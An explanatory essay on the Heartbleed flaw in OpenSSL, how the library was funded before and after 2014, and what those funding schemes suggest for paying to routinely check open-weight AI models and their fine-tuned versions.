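# Lessons from funding open-source software security after Heartbleed for open AI models

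## What was Heartbleed, and who was paying for OpenSSL?

Heartbleed was a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker can exploit) in OpenSSL, a free code library that encrypts a large part of the traffic on the internet. The OpenSSL project disclosed it on 7 April 2014. Until a server's operator installed the fix, anyone who could connect to that server could read pieces of its private memory, some of which held passwords or the secret keys on which the encryption depends. OpenSSL is open-source software, so anyone may read, use, change and share its source code. Banks, online shops, government departments and many of the best-known websites used it, but very few of them paid for its upkeep.

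Within weeks the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Linux operating system, set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and other ways of paying for the security of shared software followed over the next decade. These efforts are now relevant to AI because developers publish models that anyone can download and build on, and it is unclear who should pay for checking them. How much the software experience can teach depends on what went wrong at OpenSSL. Lack of money, the popular explanation, only partly accounts for the missed bug.

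### A false length and a missing check

OpenSSL implements SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols behind the "https" in a web address. A browser and a server use TLS to agree on secret keys and then encrypt everything they send each other. Few programmers write this code themselves. The two most popular web server programs, Apache and Nginx, used OpenSSL, as did many mail servers, chat servers and private-network tools. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, a study measuring the bug's impact, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues identified 74 groups of affected devices and software packages, including printers, firewalls and security cameras.

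TLS has an optional feature called the heartbeat, which lets one side check that the connection is still alive. It sends a short message, and the other side sends the same content back. The designers intended the feature for a variant of TLS that lacks the usual way to detect a dropped connection. Ordinary websites had little use for it, but OpenSSL included it from version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012. Operators could not turn it off in a settings file and had to rebuild the library to remove it.

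A heartbeat request has four parts: one byte for the type of message, two bytes for the length of the content, the content itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. Suppose the content is the word "hello", which takes five bytes. An honest sender writes 5 in the length field and gets "hello" back. An attacker sends the same word but writes 65,535. OpenSSL didn't check that number against the size of the message it had received, so it copied 65,535 bytes starting at the "h" and sent them back, including whatever the server had stored in memory beyond the end of the message. Two bytes cannot hold a larger number, which is why the project's advisory, OpenSSL (2014), puts the leak at up to 64 kilobytes. That limit applied to each request, and an attacker could send any number of requests.

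The data an attacker got back depended on luck, and much of it was useless. To test whether the worst case was realistic, the network company Cloudflare put up a vulnerable server and challenged the public to extract its private key, the secret that lets a server prove its identity. Two people soon did, as The Register's *OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) records in an update. One researcher sent 2.5 million requests and another only 100,000, according to Communications of the ACM. An attacker with the key could impersonate the site and, in some configurations, decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

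The fix, OpenSSL's *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, took a few lines of code. It adds up one byte for the type, two for the length field, the stated length of the content and 16 for the padding. If the sum is larger than the message that arrived, the server discards the message without replying. The cryptographer Matthew Green shows the new lines in his post *Attack of the week* (2014).

It is hard to establish how many sites were exposed, because the busiest ones had patched before anyone started a systematic count. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were exposed. They based the upper figure on a scan made two days after disclosure. About 60% of encrypted sites supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran server software known to be affected, which gives about 55%. They based the lower figure on survey data from before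 disclosure. About 33% of encrypted sites supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2, which OpenSSL had added in the same release as the heartbeat, and 73% of those ran affected server software, which gives about 24%.

Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, found heartbeats enabled on only 17.5% of encrypted sites. The gap between this figure and the 24–55% estimate is probably due to the surveys covering different sites. When Durumeric and colleagues sampled the whole public address space instead of popular sites, they found that only 11.4% of encrypted hosts supported heartbeats. The 24–55% estimate therefore applies to popular sites, not the entire web. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable.

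They found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw before 7 April. Attempts began less than a day later and eventually came from almost 700 sources. According to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014), one intrusion that started with Heartbleed, at the American hospital operator Community Health Systems, exposed data on an estimated 4.5 million patients. Because a key might have leaked without trace, security specialists advised operators to replace their keys and certificates as well as the software. Of the popular sites still vulnerable two days after disclosure, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement pointless. All of this damage and labour fell on the users of OpenSSL and did not appear in its developers' accounts.

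### What OpenSSL lived on

Those accounts were short. A small company, the OpenSSL Software Foundation, handled money for the project. It received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million in a year from consulting and support, as MIT Technology Review's *Where’s the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?* (2014) reported. The programmer Poul-Henning Kamp worked out what the donations were worth. At a good programmer's rates, Kamp, in *Quality Software Costs Money*, reckoned, they bought about 20 hours of attention a year, for a code base that he put at more than half a million lines. (The Register's count was 429,699, and the difference hardly matters at 20 hours.)

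The famous $2,000 figure is slightly misleading, because the project also had contract income. That income was somewhere below $1 million, which was little for a project of its importance, but the bigger problem was what the money was for. Companies paid for features they wanted, or for making OpenSSL run on particular systems. Steve Marquess, the foundation's president, told reporters that no money went to code review or to security audits, which are commissioned, time-limited examinations by outside specialists (KCCI, *Your Internet security relies on a few volunteers*, 2014). A good part of the paid work concerned FIPS, a US government standard that cryptographic software must meet before federal agencies may buy it. Rich Salz, who joined the team after Heartbleed, lists the need for FIPS consulting income among the reasons for the project's decline (*Software Engineering and OpenSSL is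 not an oxymoron*, 2017). The project later wrote that feature contracts had helped but never became a dependable income (OpenSSL, 2023).

The team could not simply have sold more of this work. Wheeler, a specialist in secure software development, notes that the team was already turning some paying customers away. Very few people both understood the code and had time to spare. More contracts of the usual kind would have used up that time on more features and left the old code unread. A grant not tied to a feature could have freed an existing developer from consulting or paid a new one to learn the code, but nobody was offering such a grant.

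OpenSSL had a tiny full-time staff for a library of its size and reach, though accounts disagree about the number. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, says none. Wheeler says one, as do MIT Technology Review and KCCI, which identifies him as Stephen Henson, a mathematician living in England. KCCI also reports Marquess's estimate that all the developers' labour together amounted to perhaps two full-time workers. *OpenSSL after Heartbleed*, a report of a talk by Salz and his colleague Tim Hudson, describes two developers who barely earned enough to live on, and Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC How Heartbleed Provoked the Reinvention of OpenSSL* calls them "semi-volunteers". The difference between one and none is probably a matter of definition. Henson had no other job, but much of his income came from contracts, so a count of only those paid to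 maintain OpenSSL full-time could well be zero.

Walden reports that by April 2014 OpenSSL had almost 1,500 unanswered issues, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and no release plan. The team was still supporting a version from 2005. Salz adds that newcomers needed a long time to understand the code and that the developers made very little effort to attract them. He does not attribute all of this to a lack of money. A project can publish a release policy without a budget, although overworked consultants may not have time to write one.

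### Did anyone look at the code?

Open-source programmers had a well-known reason not to worry about any of this. The writer and programmer Eric Raymond called it Linus's Law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) quotes his longer, more careful version, in which a large enough base of testers and co-developers means that almost every problem will come to light quickly and someone will find the fix obvious. Finding a flaw and fixing it are separate claims, and both depend on the base being "large enough".

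Heartbleed supports the claim about repair, because the fix was obvious and short once people knew of the flaw. It gives much less support to the claim about finding flaws, since the faulty code had been public for more than two years.

Robin Seggelmann, then a graduate student in Germany and an unpaid contributor, wrote the heartbeat code. He had also helped write the standard that defines the feature. Henson reviewed the change and entered it into OpenSSL on New Year's Eve 2011. Seggelmann said afterwards that he had forgotten the check and that Henson had not noticed it was missing. The Register concluded that perhaps only these two people had studied the code before the rest of the world adopted it. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) wrote in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that no one at the thousands of large companies using the software took the time to review the code after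 its release.

That last claim is too strong. Hudson, speaking for the team, said that outside security reviewers had gone over OpenSSL and missed the flaw, and several companies routinely ran automatic checking tools on it. Still, the number of people involved was very small for software with this many users. Walden counted 51 people who had contributed changes in the sixteen years before Heartbleed, with about seven active in a typical month. His count may be somewhat low because it relies on the name recorded with each change, and a core developer such as Henson could enter a change that somebody else had written, but even twice that number would be small. Asked about the proverb, Marquess did not reject it, but told Communications of the ACM that the important part was the word "enough", and that visible code is no help if nobody has the time or motivation to read it.

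Neel Mehta of Google's security team found the flaw on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it independently on 2 April with a new version of their fuzzing tool, which automatically feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs to make it fail. Their employers paid all of them to do this kind of work. One case can't show much, but this one suggests that open code lets outsiders check for flaws and that somebody still has to pay them to do it. Only Google's review needed the code to be open, though, because a fuzzer can send malformed messages to a running server without access to its source code.

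Earlier funding might have helped someone catch the flaw, but this is less clear than OpenSSL's budget suggests. Wheeler found that most of the standard methods of 2014 would have missed it. Three of the leading commercial static analysis tools (Coverity, Klocwork and CodeSonar), which search source code for suspicious patterns without running it, would not have caught it in normal use, even though a read past the end of a buffer is a textbook error. OpenSSL's code passed data through so many layers of indirection that the tools could not follow it. Wheeler found only one tool that detected Heartbleed without special configuration, a free program called CQual++, and the person who reported this said it was rather hard to run.

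Ordinary testing would have done no better. Most programmers test whether correct input gives the correct result, and a valid heartbeat request did. Some teams also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests run. But the mistake in OpenSSL was a missing check, and a coverage tool can only flag existing lines that the tests skip, so it could have shown every line around the missing check as covered.

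An audit in 2012 that relied on the usual tools could therefore have been expensive and still found nothing. A patient specialist reading the code line by line, as Mehta did, had a better chance, and so did the right kind of fuzzer. Lack of money explains fairly well why nobody was looking regularly, but the people who did look missed the bug for other reasons: tangled code, a programming language (C) that does not stop a program from reading beyond the end of its data, and testing habits that were common across the industry. Money could have helped with some of these problems, for instance by paying someone to simplify the code, but only if whoever spent it had known to ask for that.

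### Why the users did not pay

Many rich companies depended on OpenSSL but left the library to a couple of consultants. The usual explanation is the free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits from a shared good, so each user has a reason to let others pay for it. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, used the term in MIT Technology Review three weeks after the disclosure, and Hudson spoke of companies getting "a free ride".

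Firms can fail to fund a worthwhile audit even when all of them are sensible and well informed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 firms use the same library and each expects to lose $5,000 a year through flaws in it. An audit would cost $500,000 and halve those losses. Together the firms would save $2.5 million a year, five times the price of the audit, but each firm would save only $2,500. A firm that paid for the audit alone would be $497,500 worse off, while its 999 rivals would get the same benefit for free. So no firm pays, and each continues to lose $5,000 a year.

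If the thousand firms split the cost of the audit equally, each pays $500 and comes out $2,000 ahead. But a firm that keeps its $500 while the others pay still gets the full $2,500, provided that the audit goes ahead, and one missing contribution in a thousand will rarely stop it. Every firm can make the same calculation, so nobody buys the audit even though they all want it. In general, this problem arises whenever the audit saves each firm more than an equal share of the cost but less than the whole cost. Here, that covers any saving between $500 and $500,000, a very wide range that includes the actual saving of $2,500.

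In the same example, a firm that expected to lose more than $1 million a year would save over $500,000, so it could pay for the audit alone, purely out of self-interest. Google, with its enormous exposure, may have been in roughly that position, and a Google employee found Heartbleed by reading the code. Smaller users then got the repair free. Relying on large companies has drawbacks, because they check what matters to their own business and on their own schedule. Google patched its own servers on the day of the discovery and told the OpenSSL team eleven days later.

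Real firms knew much less than the invented ones, and many did not know that they used OpenSSL. KCCI quotes a co-founder of the security company Incapsula who first responded to Heartbleed by saying that people get what they pay for. His own company turned out to rely on OpenSSL, and he promised a donation. Kamp raised money from the users of Varnish, his program for speeding up websites. Nearly all of it came from smaller companies, although some very large ones depended on the program. He thought this was because the head of a small company often knows what software it runs, while in a large one a request for funds gets lost before it reaches anyone who could approve it. He also thought that a dozen medium-sized firms paying $500 a month would greatly help almost any project.

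Ignorance and free-riding call for different remedies. If the firms did not know, a scare and a good list of dependencies should be enough to get them to pay. If they knew and were waiting for each other, someone has to organise the payment and keep organising it after the scare has passed. The first weeks after Heartbleed gave some support to both explanations. Publicity brought in about $9,000 in donations, which was more than four years' worth at the old rate but a small fraction of one developer's salary. The larger sums came only when the Linux Foundation asked big companies to contribute to a joint fund.

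### From a code library to an AI model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, usually without its training data. The weights are numbers, often many billions of them, that a computer gradually adjusts during training until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. Running the model afterwards consists largely of multiplying and adding with those numbers. A company that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines without telling the developer.

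It can also fine-tune the model, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. An insurer might fine-tune a general model on several thousand old claims so that it sorts new ones better. This produces a new set of weights, which the insurer can keep or, if the licence allows, pass on to others who may fine-tune it again. Later versions can inherit flaws from the original, much as printers and security cameras inherited Heartbleed, and fine-tuning can add new ones.

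Many of these will be behavioural flaws, which are harmful or unreliable ways of responding that can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. A model might give dangerous medical advice when a question contains a spelling mistake. Finding such flaws takes routine scrutiny, which means planning and repeating checks without waiting for an incident or a publishable discovery. At OpenSSL, this would have meant paying someone to read each release and run fuzzers against it, month after month, with nothing to report most of the time. For an open-weight model, it would mean testing each new release and its popular fine-tuned versions for known kinds of bad behaviour, including the many versions nobody suspects of having problems.

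The incentives look similar to those around OpenSSL, since every firm that builds on a downloaded model would gain from such tests but would gain just as much if another firm paid for them. One difference is that an open model is usually backed by a company with money of its own, whereas OpenSSL had Henson and a few part-time colleagues. Since 2014, companies, foundations and at least one government have tried several ways of paying for the security of widely used open-source software. The question is which of these could pay for routine scrutiny of open-weight models, and where weights differ too much from code for the comparison to hold.

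## What did the money raised after Heartbleed achieve?

Between 2014 and 2016, the OpenSSL project fixed 91 vulnerabilities (including Heartbleed), deleted hundreds of obsolete files and began requiring a second person to approve every change. It also had, for the first time, several developers whose pay did not depend on selling features. The best-known source of that pay was the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which the Linux Foundation announced seventeen days after Heartbleed was disclosed. It is harder to say how much of this improvement the money caused, because publicity, volunteers and rival versions of OpenSSL arrived at about the same time.

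### Thirteen companies and a committee

The initiative was a consortium fund, in which several companies pool money for a shared non-profit body to spend. Thirteen companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, or $3.9 million in total. The Los Angeles Times' *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects* (2014) gives the same total. Digital Trends' *Facebook, Microsoft, Google, and peers pledge support for OpenSSL* lists the companies as Amazon, Cisco, Dell, Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NetApp, Qualcomm, Rackspace and VMware.

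Each company pledged $300,000, as the Christian Science Monitor's *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure* reports. Some reports, including CRN's *Heartbleed Prompts Open Source Donation From Cisco, Other Tech Giants*, put the pledge at $100,000 per company in all, but CRN's own total of $3.6 million works out to $300,000 for each of the twelve firms.

Five more companies joined within five weeks, bringing the fund to $5.4 million, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's executive director, told Kerner (2015), in *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues to Fund Open-Source Security Efforts*, that commitments had reached about $5.5 million by February 2015 and that the fund had allocated roughly half of that.

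A joint pledge partly solves the free-rider problem, since each firm pays knowing that a dozen others are paying too. But thousands of other firms that used OpenSSL still paid nothing. The founding members paid equal shares, regardless of how much each stood to lose. This worked because $100,000 a year is trivial for companies of this size, but the low amount also kept the fund small.

The companies that paid also chose the projects and approved the grants, through representatives on a steering committee advised by a board of outside experts. The advisers included the Linux developer Alan Cox, the law professor Eben Moglen, and Bruce Schneier and Matthew Green, both of whom had written about Heartbleed (Linux Foundation, 2014). The field was so small that Green had also co-founded the Open Crypto Audit Project, which received the money to audit OpenSSL.

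When the fund invited applications in October 2014, it set no formal requirements and asked applicants only for their project's history, its importance to the internet and their plans for the money (Linux Foundation's *CII aims to extend funding to other, critical and underfunded projects* (2014)). By 2017 applicants had to show how a grant would improve security and state the milestones they expected to reach. The committee could attach conditions and did not renew grants for projects that failed to deliver.

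Nicko van Someren of the initiative explained these rules in Linux Magazine's *The Core Infrastructure Initiative Revisited*, saying that the fund did pay for maintenance but preferred work of lasting value to work that preserved the status quo. Most funders would say the same, but the preference is awkward for anyone who wants to pay for routine scrutiny, because a person who rereads code or reruns tests has no milestone to report in a good year.

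### What the fund bought

The initiative paid two long-standing members of the OpenSSL team, Stephen Henson and Andy Polyakov, to work on the project full-time, and it funded an audit of the code. Its accounts for 2016 list $550,000 for OpenSSL and a further $95,000 for the audit. It also paid for the team to meet in person in late 2014, for the first time in fifteen years according to a Linux Foundation post from early 2015. At that meeting, the developers drafted a release strategy, a style guide and a security policy.

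The OpenSSL Software Foundation hired two more people with donations and some of its commercial income. Its president, Steve Marquess, told Krebs on Security (2015) that all four staff were "doing just what needs to be done" instead of work that brought in revenue. He also said the new staff were one reason OpenSSL was publishing so many security fixes, because the team, and not only outsiders, was now looking for flaws.

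OpenSSL was the fund's largest project but not its only one. The first round of grants also went to OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to distant machines, and to the Network Time Protocol project, whose software keeps computers' clocks in step. In June 2015 the fund announced three grants for tools that many projects could share, which Linux Foundation (2015) describes:

- $200,000 for Reproducible Builds, an effort to let anyone compile a program from its source code and get exactly the same file, bit for bit, as the one on offer for download. A mismatch would reveal that somebody had tampered with the file.
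- $60,000 for the security researcher Hanno Böck, who ran fuzzers against open-source programs and had already found several flaws in OpenSSL.
- $192,000 for a tool that would detect errors in C programs without raising false alarms. Its makers planned to try it on OpenSSL first.

The fund also tried to find neglected projects before they failed. It ran a census that scored software on how widely people used it, how many bugs it had and how quickly its developers responded. The first round identified more than 170 projects that might be at risk.

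Its other preventive scheme was the best-practices badge, a checklist of 66 criteria on matters such as version control, handling of security reports and testing. A project that meets them all can display the badge. Before its reforms, OpenSSL met 62% of the criteria and lacked, for example, encryption on its own website. It earned the badge in February 2016. By 2017 more than 600 projects had signed up and just over 60 had qualified. The badge costs little to run and gives users some information about a project's practices, but a project that follows good practices can still release a bug like Heartbleed's missing length check.

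Two of the grants had disappointing or ambiguous results. Some developers of the time software had broken away to start a rival version, NTPsec, and the fund gave a grant to each project. Linux Magazine judged that this did little to relieve the chronic shortage of money and people and left two rival projects instead of one. The fund renewed neither grant for 2017.

The second case is GnuPG, an encryption program that Werner Koch maintained largely alone. The fund committed $60,000 to him in January 2015. A few weeks later, an article on the news site ProPublica about his money troubles prompted individual donors to give him €120,000, about twice as much as the fund had given. This makes it hard to credit any later improvement in GnuPG to the grant.

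### Measuring the change at OpenSSL

Walden's study of what happened at OpenSSL is the most thorough, and covers the project up to the end of 2019. He combined the project's list of vulnerabilities with the full history of its code and an interview with Rich Salz, the only developer who agreed to talk.

To estimate how much changed, he used a method called regression discontinuity design. It fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the date of the event. The first line shows where things were heading anyway. If nothing else of importance happened at that date, the gap is an estimate of the event's effect. In symbols:

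y = α + τD + β₁(t − c) + β₂D(t − c) + ε

Here y is the monthly figure, t is the month and c is the cutoff month. D is 0 before the cutoff and 1 from the cutoff onwards. α is the level the first line reaches at the cutoff, and τ is the size of the jump there. β₁ is the slope before the cutoff, β₂ is the change in slope after it, and ε is the part of y that the two lines don't explain.

Walden compared the number of commits, the individual changes that programmers record in the code, in the 50 months before and after April 2014. His trend lines show a jump of about 122 commits a month at Heartbleed, from about 46 to 168 or 169. The trend before Heartbleed was slightly downward (a slope of −0.23), and if it had continued, there would have been about 44 commits a month by early 2015. The trend line after Heartbleed reaches about 185 by then.

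These estimates are noisy. The standard error of the jump is about 31, which implies a range of very roughly 60 to 185 extra commits a month. Even the low end would more than double the monthly number of commits.

The number of people who contributed changes to OpenSSL rose from 51 in the sixteen years before Heartbleed to 554 in the less than six years after it, but 331 of the 554 made only one commit. Without one-time contributors, the number rose from 41 to 223, still more than a fivefold increase. Part of the increase may come from better record-keeping, because the project moved to GitHub, a site where outsiders can submit changes under their own names.

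For the code itself, he compared the 25 months on each side of February 2015. He first picked this date by eye from the graphs, which is a weakness because a cutoff chosen where the data jump will always show a jump. But the project's blog confirms that the team reformatted all its code that month and kept cleaning it up afterwards. The library shrank by 12,260 statements, or 10.8%. In the two years after Heartbleed, the developers deleted 315 source files, many for obsolete systems or old, insecure versions of the protocol. The code's average complexity, measured by the number of separate paths through it, fell by 7.3%.

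His most dramatic figure, a fall in inconsistent style from 57 to 4 on the scale he used, comes mostly from the reformatting, which makes code easier to read but doesn't remove flaws. The deletions probably matter more for security, because attackers can't exploit deleted code.

Testing also improved, though from a low base. The number of unit tests, small programs that each check one part of the library, rose from 42 in the version in use at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the 2018 version. By 2019 the tests ran about 64% of the code, up from 55% in 2016. Most of these gains lasted until the end of the study. The exception was the library's size, which began growing again in 2016 as the team added features.

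### Why more reported flaws can be good news

A reader who looked only at the number of reported vulnerabilities would conclude that OpenSSL got much worse after Heartbleed and then recovered. Walden divides the record into three periods:

| | Before 2014 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported | 64 | 91 | 22 |
| Average per year | 4.00 | 30.33 | 7.33 |
| Average severity (scale of 0 to 10) | 5.63 | 5.25 | 4.18 |

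The first average is somewhat low because it spreads the 64 reports over sixteen years, but the project only began recording vulnerabilities in 2002. In the four years before Heartbleed, the average was 7 a year, almost the same as in 2017–2019. The lasting change was therefore a fall in severity, not in the number of reports.

The peak in the middle is good news if the flaws were already there, because the number of reports depends on how hard people look as well as on how many flaws the code contains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a library contains 200 flaws and its few reviewers find 2% of them a year, or four. If more people look after a scare and find 15% of the remaining flaws each year, they report 30 in the first year, about 26 in the second and 22 in the third. That leaves about 123 flaws, so the library is much safer even though its public record looks far worse.

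Walden found that this is roughly what happened. Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities reported in 2014–2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were in older code that users had already been running, in some cases for many years.

He is less convincing about the new code. Flaws take time to surface, so a count of five is weak evidence that the new code was better. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*, Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) found that the median vulnerability in the cryptographic libraries they studied was exploitable for 4.18 years, from the release that introduced it to the release that fixed it. At the end of 2016, the oldest code written after Heartbleed was less than three years old, so most of its flaws would still have been undiscovered even if it had been no better than the old code.

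Blessing and colleagues also criticise how he counted flaws by version. He counted every flaw that affected a version, including those inherited from earlier versions, so his totals can't show which version introduced the most. This doesn't affect the yearly figures, in which each flaw appears once.

The fall in reports after 2016 is ambiguous for the same reason that the rise was. If only seven reports arrive in the fourth year of the invented example, with 123 flaws left, people may have stopped looking so hard, or their methods may be unable to find the remaining flaws. More recent evidence suggests that OpenSSL still had plenty of flaws. On 27 January 2026 the project disclosed twelve new vulnerabilities, and the security company AISLE says its AI system discovered all of them. AISLE also claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received a 2025 identifier, in a post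 quoted with approval in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026).

Some of the flaws fixed that day dated from 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. They had remained through the clean-up, two audits and years of fuzzing. At least one of the twelve was newer, since OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists it as affecting only version 3.4 and later. The page also credits a researcher from another organisation alongside AISLE's.

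An unofficial tally, stack.watch's *OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, lists three vulnerabilities for 2020, 18 for 2025 and 68 for only part of 2026. It counts differently from OpenSSL and may not be exact, but the increase is clear enough. Few vulnerabilities were found in the years after 2016 at least partly because the search for them was limited.

### Audits and fuzzing

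The audit that the fund commissioned examined OpenSSL 1.1.0 in 2016. The reviewers read code and ran fuzzers. They reported two flaws that might let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, two that might let an attacker crash it, and other, smaller problems. Only one entry in OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits the audit team.

Fuzzing has a much better record on the same list. Walden found sixteen entries that name the technique or tool behind the discovery, and all sixteen name fuzzing. Nine credit OSS-Fuzz, a service that Google offers free to important open-source projects. A project's developers write a short program that passes data to some part of their library. Google's computers then run the program continuously with changing inputs, keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code, and alert the developers when something breaks. Extra checks stop the library as soon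 as it reads memory it shouldn't, so an error like Heartbleed would cause a crash instead of going unnoticed.

Nine to one isn't a fair comparison, though, because only sixteen (9%) of the 177 vulnerabilities reported by the end of 2019 have entries that include how they were found. People who use a fuzzer can name the tool, while people who notice a mistake by reading the code probably just give their own names. Many of the other 161 may therefore have been found by ordinary reading, which is how Google's Neel Mehta found Heartbleed.

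Counting vulnerability entries also undervalues audits that catch flaws before release, because those flaws are less likely to appear in the public record. In a second audit, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews, had specialists examine OpenSSL 1.1.1, focusing on its new encryption protocol and its random number generator. They found two flaws that could have let attackers crash a server. The developers fixed both before releasing the version, so users never ran the faulty code.

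The fund paid for both Böck's fuzzing and the audit, so the comparison also isn't between the fund and Google. The more useful difference between the two methods is timing. Auditors examine one version for a few weeks and can consider whether its design makes sense. A fuzzer can't assess design, but it can run again on every new version at little extra cost. For a library that changes 170 times a month, an audit report starts going out of date almost immediately.

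These methods find flaws but don't fix them. OpenSSL records who found each flaw and who wrote the fix, and they are often different people. In June 2026, OpenSSL (2026) credited one discovery to Thai Duong of the firm Calif.io, who had worked with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and the fix to Igor Ustinov. Outsiders can now search the code faster and more cheaply than in 2014, but somebody still has to check each report, write a fix that doesn't break other software and publish it for several supported versions at once. Cheaper discovery creates more of this work, which is the kind the fund paid Henson and Polyakov to do.

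### How much did the money cause?

Walden's method can show that OpenSSL changed abruptly after Heartbleed, but not that money was the reason. The gap between his two lines includes the effect of everything that happened around the cutoff, and he had no comparison project that went through the same scare without the same funding. He reasonably presents his results as the effect of Heartbleed, but it would be a mistake to read them as the effect of the Core Infrastructure Initiative.

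Some of the improvement came too early for the fund to have caused it. Coverity, one of the tools that would have missed Heartbleed, had scanned OpenSSL's code for free since 2006. The developers stopped mentioning its results in their change notes in January 2009 and started again on 5 May 2014, four weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed. The fund announced its first grants on 29 May. The team apparently made little use of Coverity for more than five years, and embarrassment or public attention seems to have been enough to make it start using the tool again.

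Much of the later work came from people the fund did not pay. In OpenSSL's contributor statistics for 2016, Henson and Polyakov account for 17% of commits and between 8 and 9% of reviews. Richard Levitte and Matthew Caswell made 48% of the commits. Salz, who did 41% of the reviews, worked for Akamai, which delivers web content for other businesses. Akamai did not help found the initiative, but by lending Salz's time it may have given OpenSSL as much as some of the founding companies did.

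Commit counts are a crude measure, since one commit may correct a spelling mistake and another may take a month. They also leave out indirect effects. Henson and Polyakov knew the old code better than almost anyone, and the newcomers presumably learned from them. The meeting the fund paid for produced the policies under which everybody else worked. Still, given these figures, it is hard to argue that the initiative's two salaries account for most of the change.

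Rival versions put further pressure on the project. Programmers may copy open-source code and develop it separately, which is called forking. Two important forks of OpenSSL appeared within months of Heartbleed. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, started LibreSSL to clean up the code. Google started BoringSSL for its Chrome browser and Android phones. Both groups began by removing old features, and OpenSSL's team soon did the same. They might have done this anyway, but the threat of losing users to a cleaner competitor probably helped.

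OpenSSL's forks, LibreSSL and BoringSSL, are a poor comparison for judging what the money achieved. Blessing and colleagues counted 153 published vulnerabilities in OpenSSL from 2010 to 2020, six in LibreSSL and one in BoringSSL. But the forks did not exist for the first four of those years, and the most widely used library attracts the most searching. A low count may mean that the code is clean or that few people are looking, and few were looking at OpenSSL before 2014. Neither fork was short of support. Google paid for BoringSSL, and the OpenBSD Foundation's *2016 Fund Raising* lists the Core Infrastructure Initiative itself among that year's large donors.

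A better test would compare OpenSSL with a library of similar age and purpose that was subject to the same alarm over Heartbleed but received no new money. GnuTLS, an independent library with much the same function, is a candidate, and Walden planned to compare the two. If activity on GnuTLS had also doubled in 2014, attention would be the likely cause. If it had stayed flat, the case that money caused OpenSSL's increase would be stronger, although the result would still be hard to interpret because OpenSSL's fame drew far more volunteers than a lesser-known project could expect.

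Without such a test, the best evidence that the money made a difference is the kind of work that got done. Volunteers and worried companies will often fix an urgent bug, but they are less likely to spend months deleting old files, answering a backlog of old issues and supporting several versions at once. The main clean-up began ten months after Heartbleed, when the headlines had faded and four people were being paid to work full-time. It seems unlikely that two consultants could have done it between contracts. The money from all sources, not only the fund, was probably necessary for this slower work. But money was not sufficient, because the same fund also paid developers of the time software, and the result there was a feud.

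### How the initiative ended

In 2017 van Someren reported that OpenSSL's developers felt they had moved from "a firefighting mode" to working on new features. He was speaking for the funder, but the fall in severity and the better testing are consistent with what he said. He also said that the initiative didn't have enough money for all the work it had to do. The three-year founding pledges had expired.

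The initiative lasted until August 2020, when the Linux Foundation merged it with two other industry groups into the Open Source Security Foundation. The blogger Philippe Cloutier, who had criticised the initiative as a reaction to one crisis, welcomed the new body because it was permanent. Cloutier (2020), in *Open Source Security Foundation*, quotes the foundation's explanation that the old fund had relied largely on grants, while the new one would rely on membership dues and targeted contributions. The badge programme continued under the new name, but direct grants carried over less smoothly. Six months after the merger, the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) still listed the funding of specific critical projects as possible future work.

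## How do OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega fund security work?

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which absorbed the Core Infrastructure Initiative in August 2020, collects dues from member companies and mostly produces things any project can use, such as tools, training courses and standards. Its sister project Alpha-Omega takes larger donations from a handful of technology companies and passes them on as grants to projects it chooses. Both are consortium funds within the Linux Foundation. In 2025, Alpha-Omega put $5.8 million into 14 projects, while OpenSSF's technical council awarded just over $660,000, according to OpenSSF (2026).

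### Dues and shared tools

OpenSSF had 117 member organisations that year. As is usual at the Linux Foundation, members in the most expensive tier each appoint someone to the governing board, and the others elect a smaller number of representatives. A technical advisory council handles engineering. The council split its $660,000 among 14 initiatives, about $47,000 each, well short of a year's salary for an experienced security engineer. OpenSSF can work on this scale because its members also lend it people. It counts more than 267 active contributors from 112 organisations.

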